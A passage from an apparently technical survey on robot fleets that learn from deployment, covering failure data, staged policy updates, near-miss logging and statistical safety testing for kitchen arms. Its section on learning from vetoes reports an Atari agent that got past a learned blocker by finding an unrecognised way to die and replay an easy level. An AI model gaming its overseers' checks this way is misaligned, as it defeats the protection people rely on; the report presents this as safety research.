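| 1 | 173.6 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

Four robots reached 80% about 2.4 times as fast as one robot, but used about 65% more robot time in total. With perfectly linear scaling, they would have been four times as fast and taken about 43 minutes. Total robot time matters more for bystanders than elapsed time, because it determines how long people spend near arms that are still learning.

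### Learning While Deploying: using failures as well

Wang and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on 16 two-armed robots. One policy learned eight tasks, including restocking a freezer, brewing tea and making cocktails. The reward was 1 if an episode succeeded and 0 otherwise. Each online run lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

Recordings from a whole fleet are mixed, since the same situation may have led to a clean success on one robot and a spill on another. Averaging the two would hide the fact that success was possible. The method therefore learns the whole distribution of values for the actions in its data and trains towards a high percentile of it. During online training, the percentile is

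90 − 30 × uncertainty

within fixed limits, where uncertainty runs from 0, when the distribution is concentrated on one value, to 1, when it is completely spread out. At an uncertainty of 0.5, for example, the method uses the 75th percentile. On the long tasks, this scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that learned a single value. Such optimism helps the robot repeat a rare success but, as with ROVE, would hide rare dangers.

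The policy scored 95% on average, compared with 76% for training on demonstrations alone and 85% each for HG-DAgger and RECAP. This average combines success rates on the four grocery tasks, which averaged about 99%, with partial-credit scores on the four long tasks, which averaged 91%. In the long tasks, each step earned one point, or half a point if the robot needed a second try or completed it with a slight flaw, so the 91% is not the share of attempts that the robot finished.

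The system also used much more failure data than the four-hour run suggests. Before going online, the policy trained on 652.5 hours of recordings. About a third of this data showed failure, with 39.2 hours of failed attempts by earlier policies and 187.9 hours of "play", in which a person deliberately explored ways the task could go wrong. A person can safely stage a dropped teacup, but staging an arm hitting a guest would require a dummy or a simulator.

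Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not explicitly model execution safety". The policy also uses new camera images only about once a second, because it chooses 30 actions at a time and the robot carries out 30 a second. As with the shorter action chunks described earlier, a faster system has to detect people between these updates.

### Collective Experience Learning: finding a success that matches a failure

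Corrections are hard to scale up, because each one occupies an operator. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, use them only to prepare the first policy. After that, the robots learn from one another's successes, an approach the team calls Collective Experience Learning. In kitchen terms, suppose an arm fails to slide a plate into the tray:

1. An operator labels the episode a failure and resets the table. The system never trains the policy to copy the failed actions.
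2. The system cuts out up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the episode did. This is usually close to where things went wrong.
3. It compares this clip with the successful episodes of the whole fleet. For each pair of moments, it measures how much the camera images and the positions of the arm's joints differ.
4. It looks for the stretch of each successful episode that matches the clip best in the same order. The stretch may last up to twice as long as the clip, because one robot may have moved more slowly.
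5. It picks the ten best matches, adds a second before and after each, and makes the policy practise them more often.

The last step uses a priority for each short sequence of successful actions:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the sequence inside a match

A sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside a match, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while the priority of a sequence outside every match falls to 0.44. The learner then draws the matched sequence about 3.3 times as often as the unmatched one. If the next failure matches the same sequence, the ratio rises to almost six. Training is ordinary cloning, so the method needs no value function.

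The team tested the final policies on two robots that had not supplied any training data, with 120 trials per task:

| Task | Largest training fleet | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

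Only the packaging task used 96 robots. Its success rate rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the effect of more robots can't be separated from the effect of more data.

Without the matching, training with 16 robots lowered success at packaging to 64.2%. Copying successes indiscriminately can therefore make a policy worse, perhaps because most of them show steps it already does well.

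The policies also outperformed people. Six operators who packaged phones by remote control succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, but their individual rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Fleet-DAgger assumes that all operators act alike, which would have been badly wrong here. *IIFL* (2023), a follow-up, instead allows each operator to do the task differently.

Because the labels record only task success, an episode in which an arm brushes someone's wrist but still packs the phone counts as a success and may become an example for 96 robots. Operators could label any contact a failure, but if the episode continues for another minute, the three-second clip won't include the contact. Ending the episode at the moment of contact would keep it in the clip. However, if the successful recordings contain no people, the closest match may be the same arm movement over an empty table, and the system would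 then make the policy practise the movement that hit someone.

### What the operators still do

Learning without corrections still takes a lot of human work. In the 96-robot run, operators labelled the outcomes, reset the scenes and watched for safety. The fleet completed 9,834 episodes in just under seven working hours, or about 24 a minute. If labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per episode, those two tasks alone would need 12 people working continuously.

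During any reset, someone's hands may also be where an arm is about to move, as happened twice in Telrandhe and Sharma's small experiment. Even if this happened only once in 10,000 resets, a fleet of this size would have about one case a day, so each arm needs the restart button recommended earlier.

The robots also had faults, on average one every 22 minutes across the fleet, or about one per robot every 35 hours of operation. The team counted 30 incidents, of which 19 began with a computing or network problem, nine with the robot's hardware and two with a robot that was not ready. The fleet lost just 1.3% of robot time to these incidents, because the system restarts only the affected robot's software while the others keep running.

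Restarting is also hazardous because the robots get their actions from computers in a data centre, and an action calculated before a crash can arrive after the restart. The arm would then move as if the scene had not changed, perhaps while someone was repairing the arm. The system prevents this by attaching an identity to every request and discarding replies meant for the crashed program, which would be useful for any robot controlled from a distance. Most of the operations that returned actions took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including time spent waiting. A stop command with the same delay would add about half a metre to the separation distance calculated earlier, so the stop function should be on the robot.

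### When one update reaches every robot

Training can make a policy much worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that after HG-DAgger training with a single robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7% on the test robots, possibly because the policy had adapted too closely to one workplace and one operator. Adding robots did not always help, since HG-DAgger scored 80% on that task with eight robots and 63.3% with 16. If a fleet installed updates automatically, every household would receive a policy that had got worse.

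An update can also raise the danger to people without lowering task success. Suppose a new policy causes a dangerous contact once in 1,000 episodes. At the pace of the 96-robot run, the fleet would have one about every 42 minutes, while a single robot would have one about every 67 hours. The problem would show up much sooner in the fleet. But if engineers need half an hour to withdraw the policy, the fleet would run another 720 episodes in that time, compared with seven or eight for a single robot, and the expected number of further dangerous contacts would be 0.7.

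A bad update also overwhelms the operators. Suppose ten people look after 100 robots, each of which needs help 5% of the time. On average, five robots need help at once, so somebody is usually free. If an update triples that rate, 15 robots need help at once and the queue keeps growing. Sharing operators works well when robots need help independently, but robots with the same policy can all need it at the same time. Each operator then has less time to notice anything a robot has not reported, such as a child near an arm that is working normally.

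The robots may be running different versions of the policy. With SOP and Learning While Deploying, a robot loads new weights only between episodes, so one in the middle of a long task keeps the old version while its neighbour has the new one. Waiting for the episode to end avoids a sudden change of behaviour mid-movement. But an operator who has learned what to expect from one arm may be wrong about the next. The new version's first movement also comes just after someone has reset the scene. After an accident, investigators would need to know which version produced the movement. The system for Collective Experience Learning records the version with each reply.

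### Staged release and rollback

Software companies often send an update to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. For a fleet of kitchen arms, a staged release could work like this:

1. Engineers freeze a candidate policy and give it a version number.
2. They test it away from people, from ordinary starting positions and from situations in which earlier versions failed.
3. Two robots run it, each with its own operator, while the rest keep the old version.
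4. If takeovers, contact forces and distances to people stay within limits set in advance, the release grows in steps to the whole fleet.
5. If any limit is crossed, the affected arms stop and go back to the previous version, which each robot has kept in storage.

Rollback should cover the data as well. If recordings from the bad version stay in the training set, the next policy may learn the same fault, so every recording needs a version number too. The speed and force limits should not be part of the update.

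A staged release limits harm better than it detects rare dangers. Two robots running the same bad policy as before would complete about 240 episodes in eight hours, with about a 21% chance of even one dangerous contact. The whole fleet would complete 11,520 episodes in that time and have about 12 such contacts. Engineers should therefore also count near misses, which are more common.

The papers on SOP, Learning While Deploying and Collective Experience Learning do not report a staged release or a way to roll back a bad policy. SOP can undo an incomplete upload, and Collective Experience Learning can restart a crashed learner from a saved copy, but neither safeguard would detect a policy that runs without software errors and makes a robot hit someone.

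All three systems instead send out new weights throughout training. SOP does this every 25 training steps, Learning While Deploying every 50 and Collective Experience Learning every 500. SOP removes RECAP's pause between rounds to learn faster, but engineers could have used that pause to test each version.

Frequent updates may not be worth the risk. In a phone-packaging test with 16 robots, updating every 500 steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. A company could also limit frequent updates to robots at a closed training site, like the one used for the 96 robots, and send only versions that have passed the tests to robots in homes.

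## Gathering failure data without waiting for injuries

A closed training site keeps unproven policies away from the public, but its recordings contain few encounters with people. Most failure data have the same gap. Task failures are easy to record because robots drop things every day, but recordings of a robot about to hurt someone are rare, and letting the robot continue in order to collect more would be unethical.

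### What each method counts as a failure

The methods described so far use different kinds of failure data and depend on different people to label them:

| Method | Failure data | Source of the label | Effect of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | The step just before each takeover, with a reward of −1 | The operator's decision to take over | A needless takeover makes a good action look bad |
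| RECAP | Whole failed episodes | A person who marks the outcome | A success marked as a failure lowers the value of everything that led to it |
| HIL-SERL | About 1,000 examples of the unfinished task, alongside 200 of the finished one | The operator who steers the arm to produce them | The policy earns rewards for unfinished work |
| Sirius-Fleet | The moments before each takeover, as examples of danger | The operator's decision to take over | The alarm inherits the operator's blind spots |
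| Collective Experience Learning | The last seconds of failed episodes, only to search for similar successes | The operator who marks the outcome | A failure marked as a success becomes an example to copy |

Takeovers can be poor labels for failure. The error rates in the shape-sorting study described earlier imply that about 23% of the corrections people made to the strong robot were needless, compared with less than 1% for the weak one. A method that treats every takeover as a failure may therefore learn from a higher proportion of false alarms as the robot improves.

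The failure classifier can also miss dangers. Liu and colleagues retrain Sirius-Fleet's classifier on the latest round of takeovers, so it follows the operators' current sense of risk. If operators grow careless around a robot that usually works, the classifier will become less sensitive too.

Luo and colleagues report that HIL-SERL's success classifier generally gets more than 95% of its test examples right. The remaining errors matter because training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, even if the reward is a mistake. If the classifier mistook 1% of unfinished scenes for success, and its errors were independent, an episode of 100 such images would have a 63% chance of at least one undeserved reward. Real errors are worse because they tend to cluster in particular views, and the policy can learn to return to those views. When necessary, the team collects extra examples to correct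 these errors.

### What a successful rescue hides

When an operator takes over in time, nobody sees what the robot would have done, so it's hard to tell whether the takeover was needed. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 episodes, operators take over 40 times because an arm is close to someone, and no arm touches anyone. Without those takeovers, the policy might have hit nobody, or it might have hit someone in as many as 40 episodes, which is one in every 250. The recordings could look the same in either case. Statisticians call such data censored, because observation stops before the event being studied can happen.

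Better operators censor more of the failure data because they intervene before the outcome is known. This leaves near misses of unknown severity and almost no contact with people. Automatic rescues have the same effect, including those in a later version of Deng and colleagues' UniIntervene, which keeps the human operator only as a backup.

In a simulator, researchers can restart from the moment the operator took over and see what would have happened without the takeover. In a kitchen, the best substitute may be to save the movement the policy had planned at that moment. With Learning While Deploying, for example, the plan would cover up to a second, which is long enough to show whether the arm was heading for somebody's wrist. The plan can't show whether the person would have moved away.

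### How rare the important events are

Suppose someone is within the kitchen arm's reach in one of every 200 episodes, and the policy mishandles one in 50 of those encounters, for example by moving towards a hand instead of waiting. The chance per episode is

1/200 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

At 100 episodes a day, one arm would mishandle an encounter about once in 100 days. A fleet of 96 arms would do so about once a day, which is often enough to learn from, but each failure would involve a real person.

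Task failures would also far outnumber these events in the data. If the arm fails at its task in one of every ten episodes, the log contains 1,000 task failures for each mishandled encounter. A training program that drew 256 failures at random would usually get none that involved a person.

Counting images instead of events makes a dataset look larger than it is. HIL-SERL's 1,200 examples are equivalent to about ten attempts of ten seconds each. That is enough to recognise one finished task in one place, but ten encounters with people would cover very few of the ways someone can obstruct a robot arm.

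### Learning from vetoes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a program could learn to prevent disasters from a person's vetoes. They used three Atari games and declared certain events catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Training had three stages:

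1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, the game received a safe action instead and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network called the blocker learned to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold so that it would rather block a safe action than miss a catastrophic one.
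3. The blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed. An agent could repeat the first level, where points were easier to earn, by dying at the right moment. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker did not recognise the danger. Deaths then rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which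 cut the death rate by a factor of 20. With a robot arm, people might discover such labelling mistakes only after the arm had hurt someone.

Large penalties without blocking were less effective, and agents trained this way never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was probably because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. A blocker therefore has to stay on after the policy seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes. The Pong blocker also worked without retraining on other agents, including one that had learned to seek catastrophes, so a blocker could in principle stay in place while a fleet's policy changes.

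Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). It took so little time because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

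Collecting the same 120 examples in the kitchen would take much more labour. At one mishandled encounter per 10,000 episodes of 30 seconds, an operator would have to watch for 10,000 hours. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the operator only when the agent gets close to danger. If the operator watched only the episodes in which someone was within the robot's reach, the labour would fall to 50 hours, provided that the system that calls the operator never missed a person. Collecting the examples would still take 125 days with the fleet of 96, or about 33 years with one arm.

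The games were also easier to supervise than a robot working around people. The researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment action could avert, and they slowed the game down for the person watching, which a supervisor can't do when a real child reaches for a cup.

### Staged failures

Researchers can cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes a dataset of 5,202 real recordings from 100 tasks. Of these recordings, 4,545 show failures, and people produced 4,995 by remote control. *Guardian* (2025) argues that failures are more realistic when a policy produces them by itself, as in its UR5-Fail dataset. Both datasets cover only task failure. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on unrealistic simulations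 or small real-world datasets, and for lacking corrections that a robot could carry out.

Generated video can add to a small collection of recorded failures. *FailureGen* (2026) describes a world model that transfers the motion from recorded failures into recordings of successful attempts. The failures were again task failures, this time in passing a reel from one arm to the other and stacking it. With 75 generated clips added to 66 real training episodes, a detector caught 33 of 36 failures instead of 28, and its false alarms fell from five to none in 41 clean episodes. Some of the gain may be luck, since there were so few events.

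Collisions with people are harder to stage. For *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) recorded an actor beside a robot arm in six scenarios. Three include a staged collision: during a handover, while the actor polishes a box that the robot is holding, and while the actor stands within reach looking away. The researchers told the actor to behave as if each collision were accidental. The dataset contains 4,431 laser scans (about seven minutes), along with the positions of the actor's head, hands and shoulders and data from the robot's joints. Plahl and colleagues know of only two other datasets with both intended contact and accidental collisions, CHICO and HARPER.

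*LiHRA* covers contact with people, but not injury. The actor knew the collisions were coming, so the recordings are weak evidence of how a surprised person moves. Three collision scenarios with one arm are also too few to train a detector for other homes and robots.

The method for estimating contact force may be more widely useful than the recordings. It needs no touch sensors, only joints that measure torque:

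external torque = measured torque − torque the arm's own movement should need

A fleet could log this difference in every episode and look for unexplained resistance. The calculation needs an accurate model of the arm and its load, since a jug that is fuller than expected could look like a push.

An instrumented dummy, with force sensors under its padding, could take harder blows than an actor, but none of the datasets above uses one. Researchers could also use a dummy to measure how often the arm would have hit someone too hard if the operator hadn't taken over. The operator would watch as usual and signal each takeover, but the system would ignore a random half of the signals and let the arm continue, which would be too dangerous with a person. If the system ignored 100 signals and the dummy registered 30 blows above the force limit, about 30% of takeovers were necessary to prevent such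 a blow, give or take nine percentage points. The result would hold only for people who keep still, because a dummy doesn't flinch or reach for a cup.

### Simulated people and generated accidents

A simulator can include moving people and record exactly when a robot touches them. LIBERO-Safety's demonstrations include a simulated hand but no collisions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) provides moving people and collisions in 2,940 episodes, in which a mobile robot follows a walking person or moves objects in the same room. It also includes near misses, in which the robot and person come within 1.5 m without touching, and labels these as safe, so a monitor has to distinguish being close from being about to collide.

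Three large vision-language models did this poorly. The best result was 56% on a score that gives equal weight to safe scenes, collisions with objects and collisions with people, while a human expert reached 74%. On average across models and types of input, they recognised 57% of imminent collisions with a person and correctly judged only 44% of near misses to be harmless. Even the expert, with all the camera views, raised false alarms on 22% of near misses. Newer models may do better, but to be useful they must also answer before contact, and the clips of imminent human contact ended only 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before the touch.

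These episodes cover contact with people, but the labels record only whether contact occurred, so a brushed sleeve counts the same as a blow to the head. Labelling near misses as safe is sensible for measuring false alarms, but a policy should not learn from those labels as if they were approval. Saunders and colleagues object more broadly that it is hard to simulate how people change their behaviour in response to a machine.

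Accidents can also be generated as video. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) took opening frames from ordinary robot recordings, used an image model to add a danger such as a knife near a hand, and used a video model to continue the scene. The training set combines 6,000 of these clips with 6,000 safe ones. In the dangerous scenes, the right response is to stay still. Training on this set reduced one robot model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. A model that never moved would score 0%, so the figure means little unless the model is also tested on ordinary tasks.

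Most of the injuries in the dataset are not the kind a learning robot would cause by mistake. The direct-harm clips show a robot obeying a malicious instruction, but the kitchen arm would be more likely to hurt a guest while following a harmless one. The indirect-harm clips are closer to ordinary errors, such as pushing an object towards the edge of a table, where it could fall on somebody. Generated video also lacks measured forces and distances. The dataset teaches the robot to stay still, which is the wrong response if the gripper has already closed on a finger.

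### What failure detectors learn

Some detectors that raise an alarm during an episode need examples of failure, including the one in *SAFE* (2025), which turns the internal signals of a vision-language-action model into a failure score. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Each episode has a single label, so training raises the score throughout a failed episode, including the part before anything went wrong. On simulated tasks that were not in the training data, a failed episode scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best earlier method.

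Collecting 30 failures per task is practical when a failure means a dropped cup. But at the rate calculated above, one arm would take more than eight years to mishandle 30 encounters with people. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes collecting failures as costly and potentially unsafe, and presents a detector that needs no failure data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced one, called FAIL-Detect. Like ARMADA's monitor FLOAT, FAIL-Detect raises an alarm when an episode differs too much from successful ones.

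These researchers use a method called conformal prediction to set the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If the next successful run is like the others, it has a one in 20 chance of producing the highest score of all, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

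The guarantee applies only to successful runs and doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. FAIL-Detect's accuracy, calculated the same way as FLOAT's, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots with the best scoring method in each test. When the researchers changed the scene, for instance by using a towel of an unfamiliar colour, thresholds from the old scene sometimes made the detector flag most episodes, including successful ones.

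Xu and colleagues also tried recalibrating the threshold with successful episodes from the changed scene. If the change is a guest at the table, those episodes might include some in which the arm narrowly missed the guest, and the detector would then learn to accept near misses. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a vision-language model that discards anomalies which do not threaten the task. That model could discard a hand beside the gripper as one such anomaly.

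All of these detectors look for task failure. In one of FAIL-Detect's tests, a person reached into the robot's workspace and pulled on a towel while two robot arms were folding it, but the label still depended on how the folding turned out.

### Repairing failures with human video

A failed episode shows what went wrong, but not what would have worked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate the missing correction without an operator. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), uses one model that predicts the result of a movement and another that scores progress. Both models first train on videos of people handling objects and then on robot data. If the kitchen arm closes its gripper beside a cup, the procedure would be:

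1. The system searches successful episodes for a moment with similar progress and a similar-looking scene. If nothing is close enough, it generates no correction.
2. It generates several alternative movements, steering them towards what worked in the successful episode.
3. The first model predicts where each movement would lead, and the second picks the best result.
4. The policy trains on the chosen movement instead of the one that failed.

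Average success over seven real tasks on two types of robot rose from 40% to 81%. Each task needed 25 demonstrations and two rounds of 20 episodes. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes but did not correct the robot. The researchers also recreated 30 failure situations and tried some of the proposed movements. The robot recovered in 19 cases with the highest-ranked movement and in one with the lowest-ranked.

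DGAC has a safety advantage over trial and error because the robot can compare bad alternatives without carrying them out. But it covers only task failure, and even there it can miss irreversible damage. Annotators found that in eight of 37 failed episodes, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The system still used 18% of the frames after the error for training. Chen and colleagues explain that its checks do not always detect an irreversible change. The human videos also don't teach the system about harm to people, because they show hands doing tasks rather than getting in the way of a robot arm.

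### What a near-miss record should contain

Robot datasets often discard failed and nearly failed episodes or label them only coarsely, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). This survey recommends recording the situation beforehand, when the failure began, its type and cause, how the robot and objects changed, what the recovery was and whether it worked. A near miss with a person needs some further entries:

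- the smallest distance between robot and person, the speed at which they were approaching each other, the body part at risk and the measurement error
- any contact force, or the unexplained joint torque if there is no force sensor
- the version of the policy and the movement it had planned next
- what ended the danger: the operator, a shield, an alarm or the person moving away
- when the danger began and when the robot responded
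- what the operator could see at the time

With these entries, an engineer can estimate how serious a near miss was, even though the takeover kept anyone from seeing what would have happened. Suppose an operator takes over when the gripper is 6 cm from a wrist resting on the table, and the saved plan continues through the wrist. At 0.4 m/s, the gripper would have hit the wrist 0.15 seconds later with a force of about 110 N, given the mass and stiffness from the earlier collision example. At 0.05 m/s, it would have hit 1.2 seconds later with about 14 N. RLIF would score both takeovers as −1.

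When the danger began is partly a matter of opinion. The surgical-robot study averaged three annotators' judgements for most of its failures, and near misses probably need similar care.

The system should save records according to a fixed rule, for example whenever the arm moves faster than a set speed within a set distance of a person. If only takeovers trigger a record, the log will omit every danger the operator missed. The system should also count encounters in which nothing went wrong, since ten near misses in 50 encounters are much more alarming than ten in 5,000.

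Records from homes also raise privacy problems. Plahl and colleagues point out that laser scans do not capture identifiable images of people. Distances, speeds and joint data would cover most of the list, so a company could delete the video after reviewing it. The people in the room should have a simple way to report an incident, because they may feel a contact that no sensor registers.

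## Testing whether a learning robot is safe enough around people

A count of near misses is evidence about safety only when divided by the time the robot spent near people. Published results usually report other counts, such as completed tasks.

### Why the usual figures can mislead

A success rate leaves out injuries that don't stop the task. Throughput, the number of tasks finished per hour, can improve while people become less safe. Suppose an arm makes dangerous contact with someone in one of every 10,000 episodes, and engineers raise its pace from 60 episodes an hour to 120. The risk per episode stays the same, but the arm now makes dangerous contact twice as often per hour.

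The takeover rate looks more relevant, because operators do sometimes step in to protect someone. But it falls both when the policy improves and when the operator stops noticing:

| | First week | Later, with a better policy | Later, with a less attentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that become dangerous | 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Share of these that the operator notices | 90% | 90% | 30% |
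| Episodes with a takeover | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Dangerous episodes that nobody stops | 1% | 0.3% | 7% |

The last two columns have the same takeover rate, but in one of them the operator fails to stop about 20 times as many dangerous episodes. To tell them apart, reviewers have to watch episodes in which the operator did not intervene. If they watch 200 of these, chosen at random, and recognise every danger, they should find about one dangerous episode with the better policy and about 14 with the inattentive operator. At 30 seconds an episode, this takes under two hours.

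The engineers can also test the operator directly. At random moments, a colleague slides a padded dummy arm into the robot's path, and the system records whether the operator reacts and how quickly. These tests provide the data for the second row of the table without waiting for real dangers, though operators who expect the dummy will probably watch more carefully than usual.

### Measures that concern people

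Five measures come closer to the question, and each has a weakness that another can partly cover:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The smallest gap between robot and person in each encounter, with the speed at that moment | The sensors may have missed the closest person |
| Contact force | The peak force and the body part | No contact in a short test says little about how hard the next one will be |
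| Shield activations | How often the shield stopped or changed a movement, and how close the person was by the time the arm stopped | The count falls if the policy improves, but also if a sensor fails |
| Missed detections | How often, and for how long, the system failed to register a person | Only a separate set of sensors or a human reviewer can find them |
| Near misses per hour of human presence | Events that meet a definition fixed in advance, and the hours during which someone was within reach | A loose definition can hide most of them |

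A distance alone is hard to judge because the safe distance depends on speed. With the figures used earlier, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs 0.97 m to be sure of stopping in time, and at half that speed it needs about 0.65 m. It is more informative to record the margin:

margin = actual distance − distance needed to stop in time

A person 0.8 m away has a margin of −0.17 m beside the faster arm and +0.15 m beside the slower one. Reviewers should look at the worst margin in each encounter, since a single dangerous moment can be lost in an average. A negative margin doesn't always mean danger. If safety depends on limiting the robot's force rather than on keeping people at a distance, people may come close, and the force measurements matter more.

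A percentage can also make a person detector look safer than it is. Suppose the detector finds the person in 99% of images. At ten images a second, someone who stays for ten minutes appears in 6,000 images, and the detector misses them in 60. If the misses are scattered, the robot loses sight of the person for a few tenths of a second at a time. If all 60 are consecutive, it loses sight of the person for six seconds, long enough to cross the room. Test results should therefore include the longest gap as well as the percentage.

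The hours people spend near a robot matter because robots spend very different amounts of time alone. Suppose two robots each work for 600 hours. The first has six near misses and spends 12 hours near people, while the second has ten near misses and spends 200 hours near people. The first has fewer near misses, but its rate per hour near people is 0.5, ten times the second's rate of 0.05.

Estimating the number of injuries from near misses requires knowing how many near misses occur for each injury, and that ratio may change with every new policy.

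### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot harms nobody in n trials. If each trial independently carries a probability p of harm, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Risk per trial that the result cannot exclude | Time at 30 seconds a trial |
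|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 | 1 hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |

The first row shows the number of trials used to test each final policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. That number is reasonable for telling an 80% success rate from a 98% one. But even if someone had stood beside the robot in every trial and nobody had been hurt, the result could not rule out a rate of one injury in every 40 attempts.

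A robot has to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. If its true risk is 1 in 30,000, three times better than the target of 1 in 10,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an event. To pass 95% of the time, its true risk must be about 1 in 600,000. One event in n trials raises the upper bound on the risk from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 1 in 6,300 for 30,000 trials. The testers should choose n before they start, because the bound loses its stated confidence if they keep extending the test until the results look good.

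The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are in tests with people. In the handover study described earlier, twelve participants made 360 handovers and every contact stayed below 10 N. If all 360 were independent, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding 10 N would be about 0.8% per handover. But a robot might be gentle with most people and rough with someone who has a tremor or pulls back suddenly. The sample size for estimating the share of people with whom it would exceed 10 N is only 12, which gives an upper bound of 22%.

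Trials with nobody present are an even bigger problem. In the kitchen example, someone is within reach in one of every 200 episodes, so 30,000 ordinary episodes contain about 150 encounters. The test takes 250 hours and shows only that the arm mishandles fewer than 2% of encounters. Staging 150 encounters with a dummy would give the same bound in 75 minutes, provided that they resemble real ones. That condition is hard to meet, because testers tend to repeat the situations they have thought of. Staged encounters are still the better use of the time, and testers can then use ordinary operation to find the situations they left out.

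A risk of 1 in 10,000 per episode still means about one event a day in the fleet of 96 kitchen arms described earlier. To show that the fleet has fewer than one event a year, the engineers would need more than 10 million clean episodes, which is about ten years of continuous work for one arm. Testing the policy can't provide that assurance on its own, so most of it must come from physical limits that hold whatever the policy does.

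### What an update does to the evidence

A record of harmless episodes is evidence only about the version of the policy that was tested. Suppose a company releases 30 versions in a row, and each completes 1,000 episodes without harm. Together, the 30,000 episodes bound the average risk of the 30 versions at 1 in 10,000 per episode. But the newest version has been tested for only 1,000 episodes, so it could still hurt someone in about 1 of every 330. If it did, and the other 29 versions were harmless, the average risk would still be 1 in 10,000.

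Successive versions of a policy are often nearly the same, so trials of an old version can provide some evidence about the new one. But training can also make a policy much worse, as the stool-assembly run showed, so engineers need to check the similarity each time. An easy check is to feed the new version the saved sensor data from earlier encounters, including near misses, and compare its planned movements with the old version's. If the new version plans to reach through a person's wrist where the old one waited, engineers find out before any arm moves. Engineers learn less from a match, because the new version will soon reach situations that the recordings don't contain.

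Evidence about parts that haven't changed carries over much better. The risk in an encounter is a product:

risk of harm = chance of a dangerous command × chance that the limits fail to contain it

Suppose the old policy gave no dangerous command in 300 staged encounters, which bounds the first factor at 1%. Suppose also that the speed limit, force limit and shield contained all of 3,000 dangerous commands that the testers sent on purpose, which bounds the second at 0.1%. The product is 1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system directly to that level would take 300,000 clean encounters. (Because each factor has its own 5% chance of being wrong, confidence in the product is at least 90%, not 95%.)

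After an update, the engineers can assume that the new policy gives a dangerous command in every encounter until they have repeated the 300 encounters. Even under that assumption, the limits keep the risk below 1 in 1,000.

This works only if the 3,000 commands cover whatever a later policy might do. They should include random movements, extreme movements and deliberate attempts to find a gap, because a policy can also find one during training, as the Road Runner agent did.

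How much carries over also depends on the kind of limit:

- A motor that physically cannot press harder than 50 N keeps its evidence through any change of software.
- A speed or force limit in a separate controller keeps its evidence if the update cannot alter it and the arm carries nothing heavier or sharper than before.
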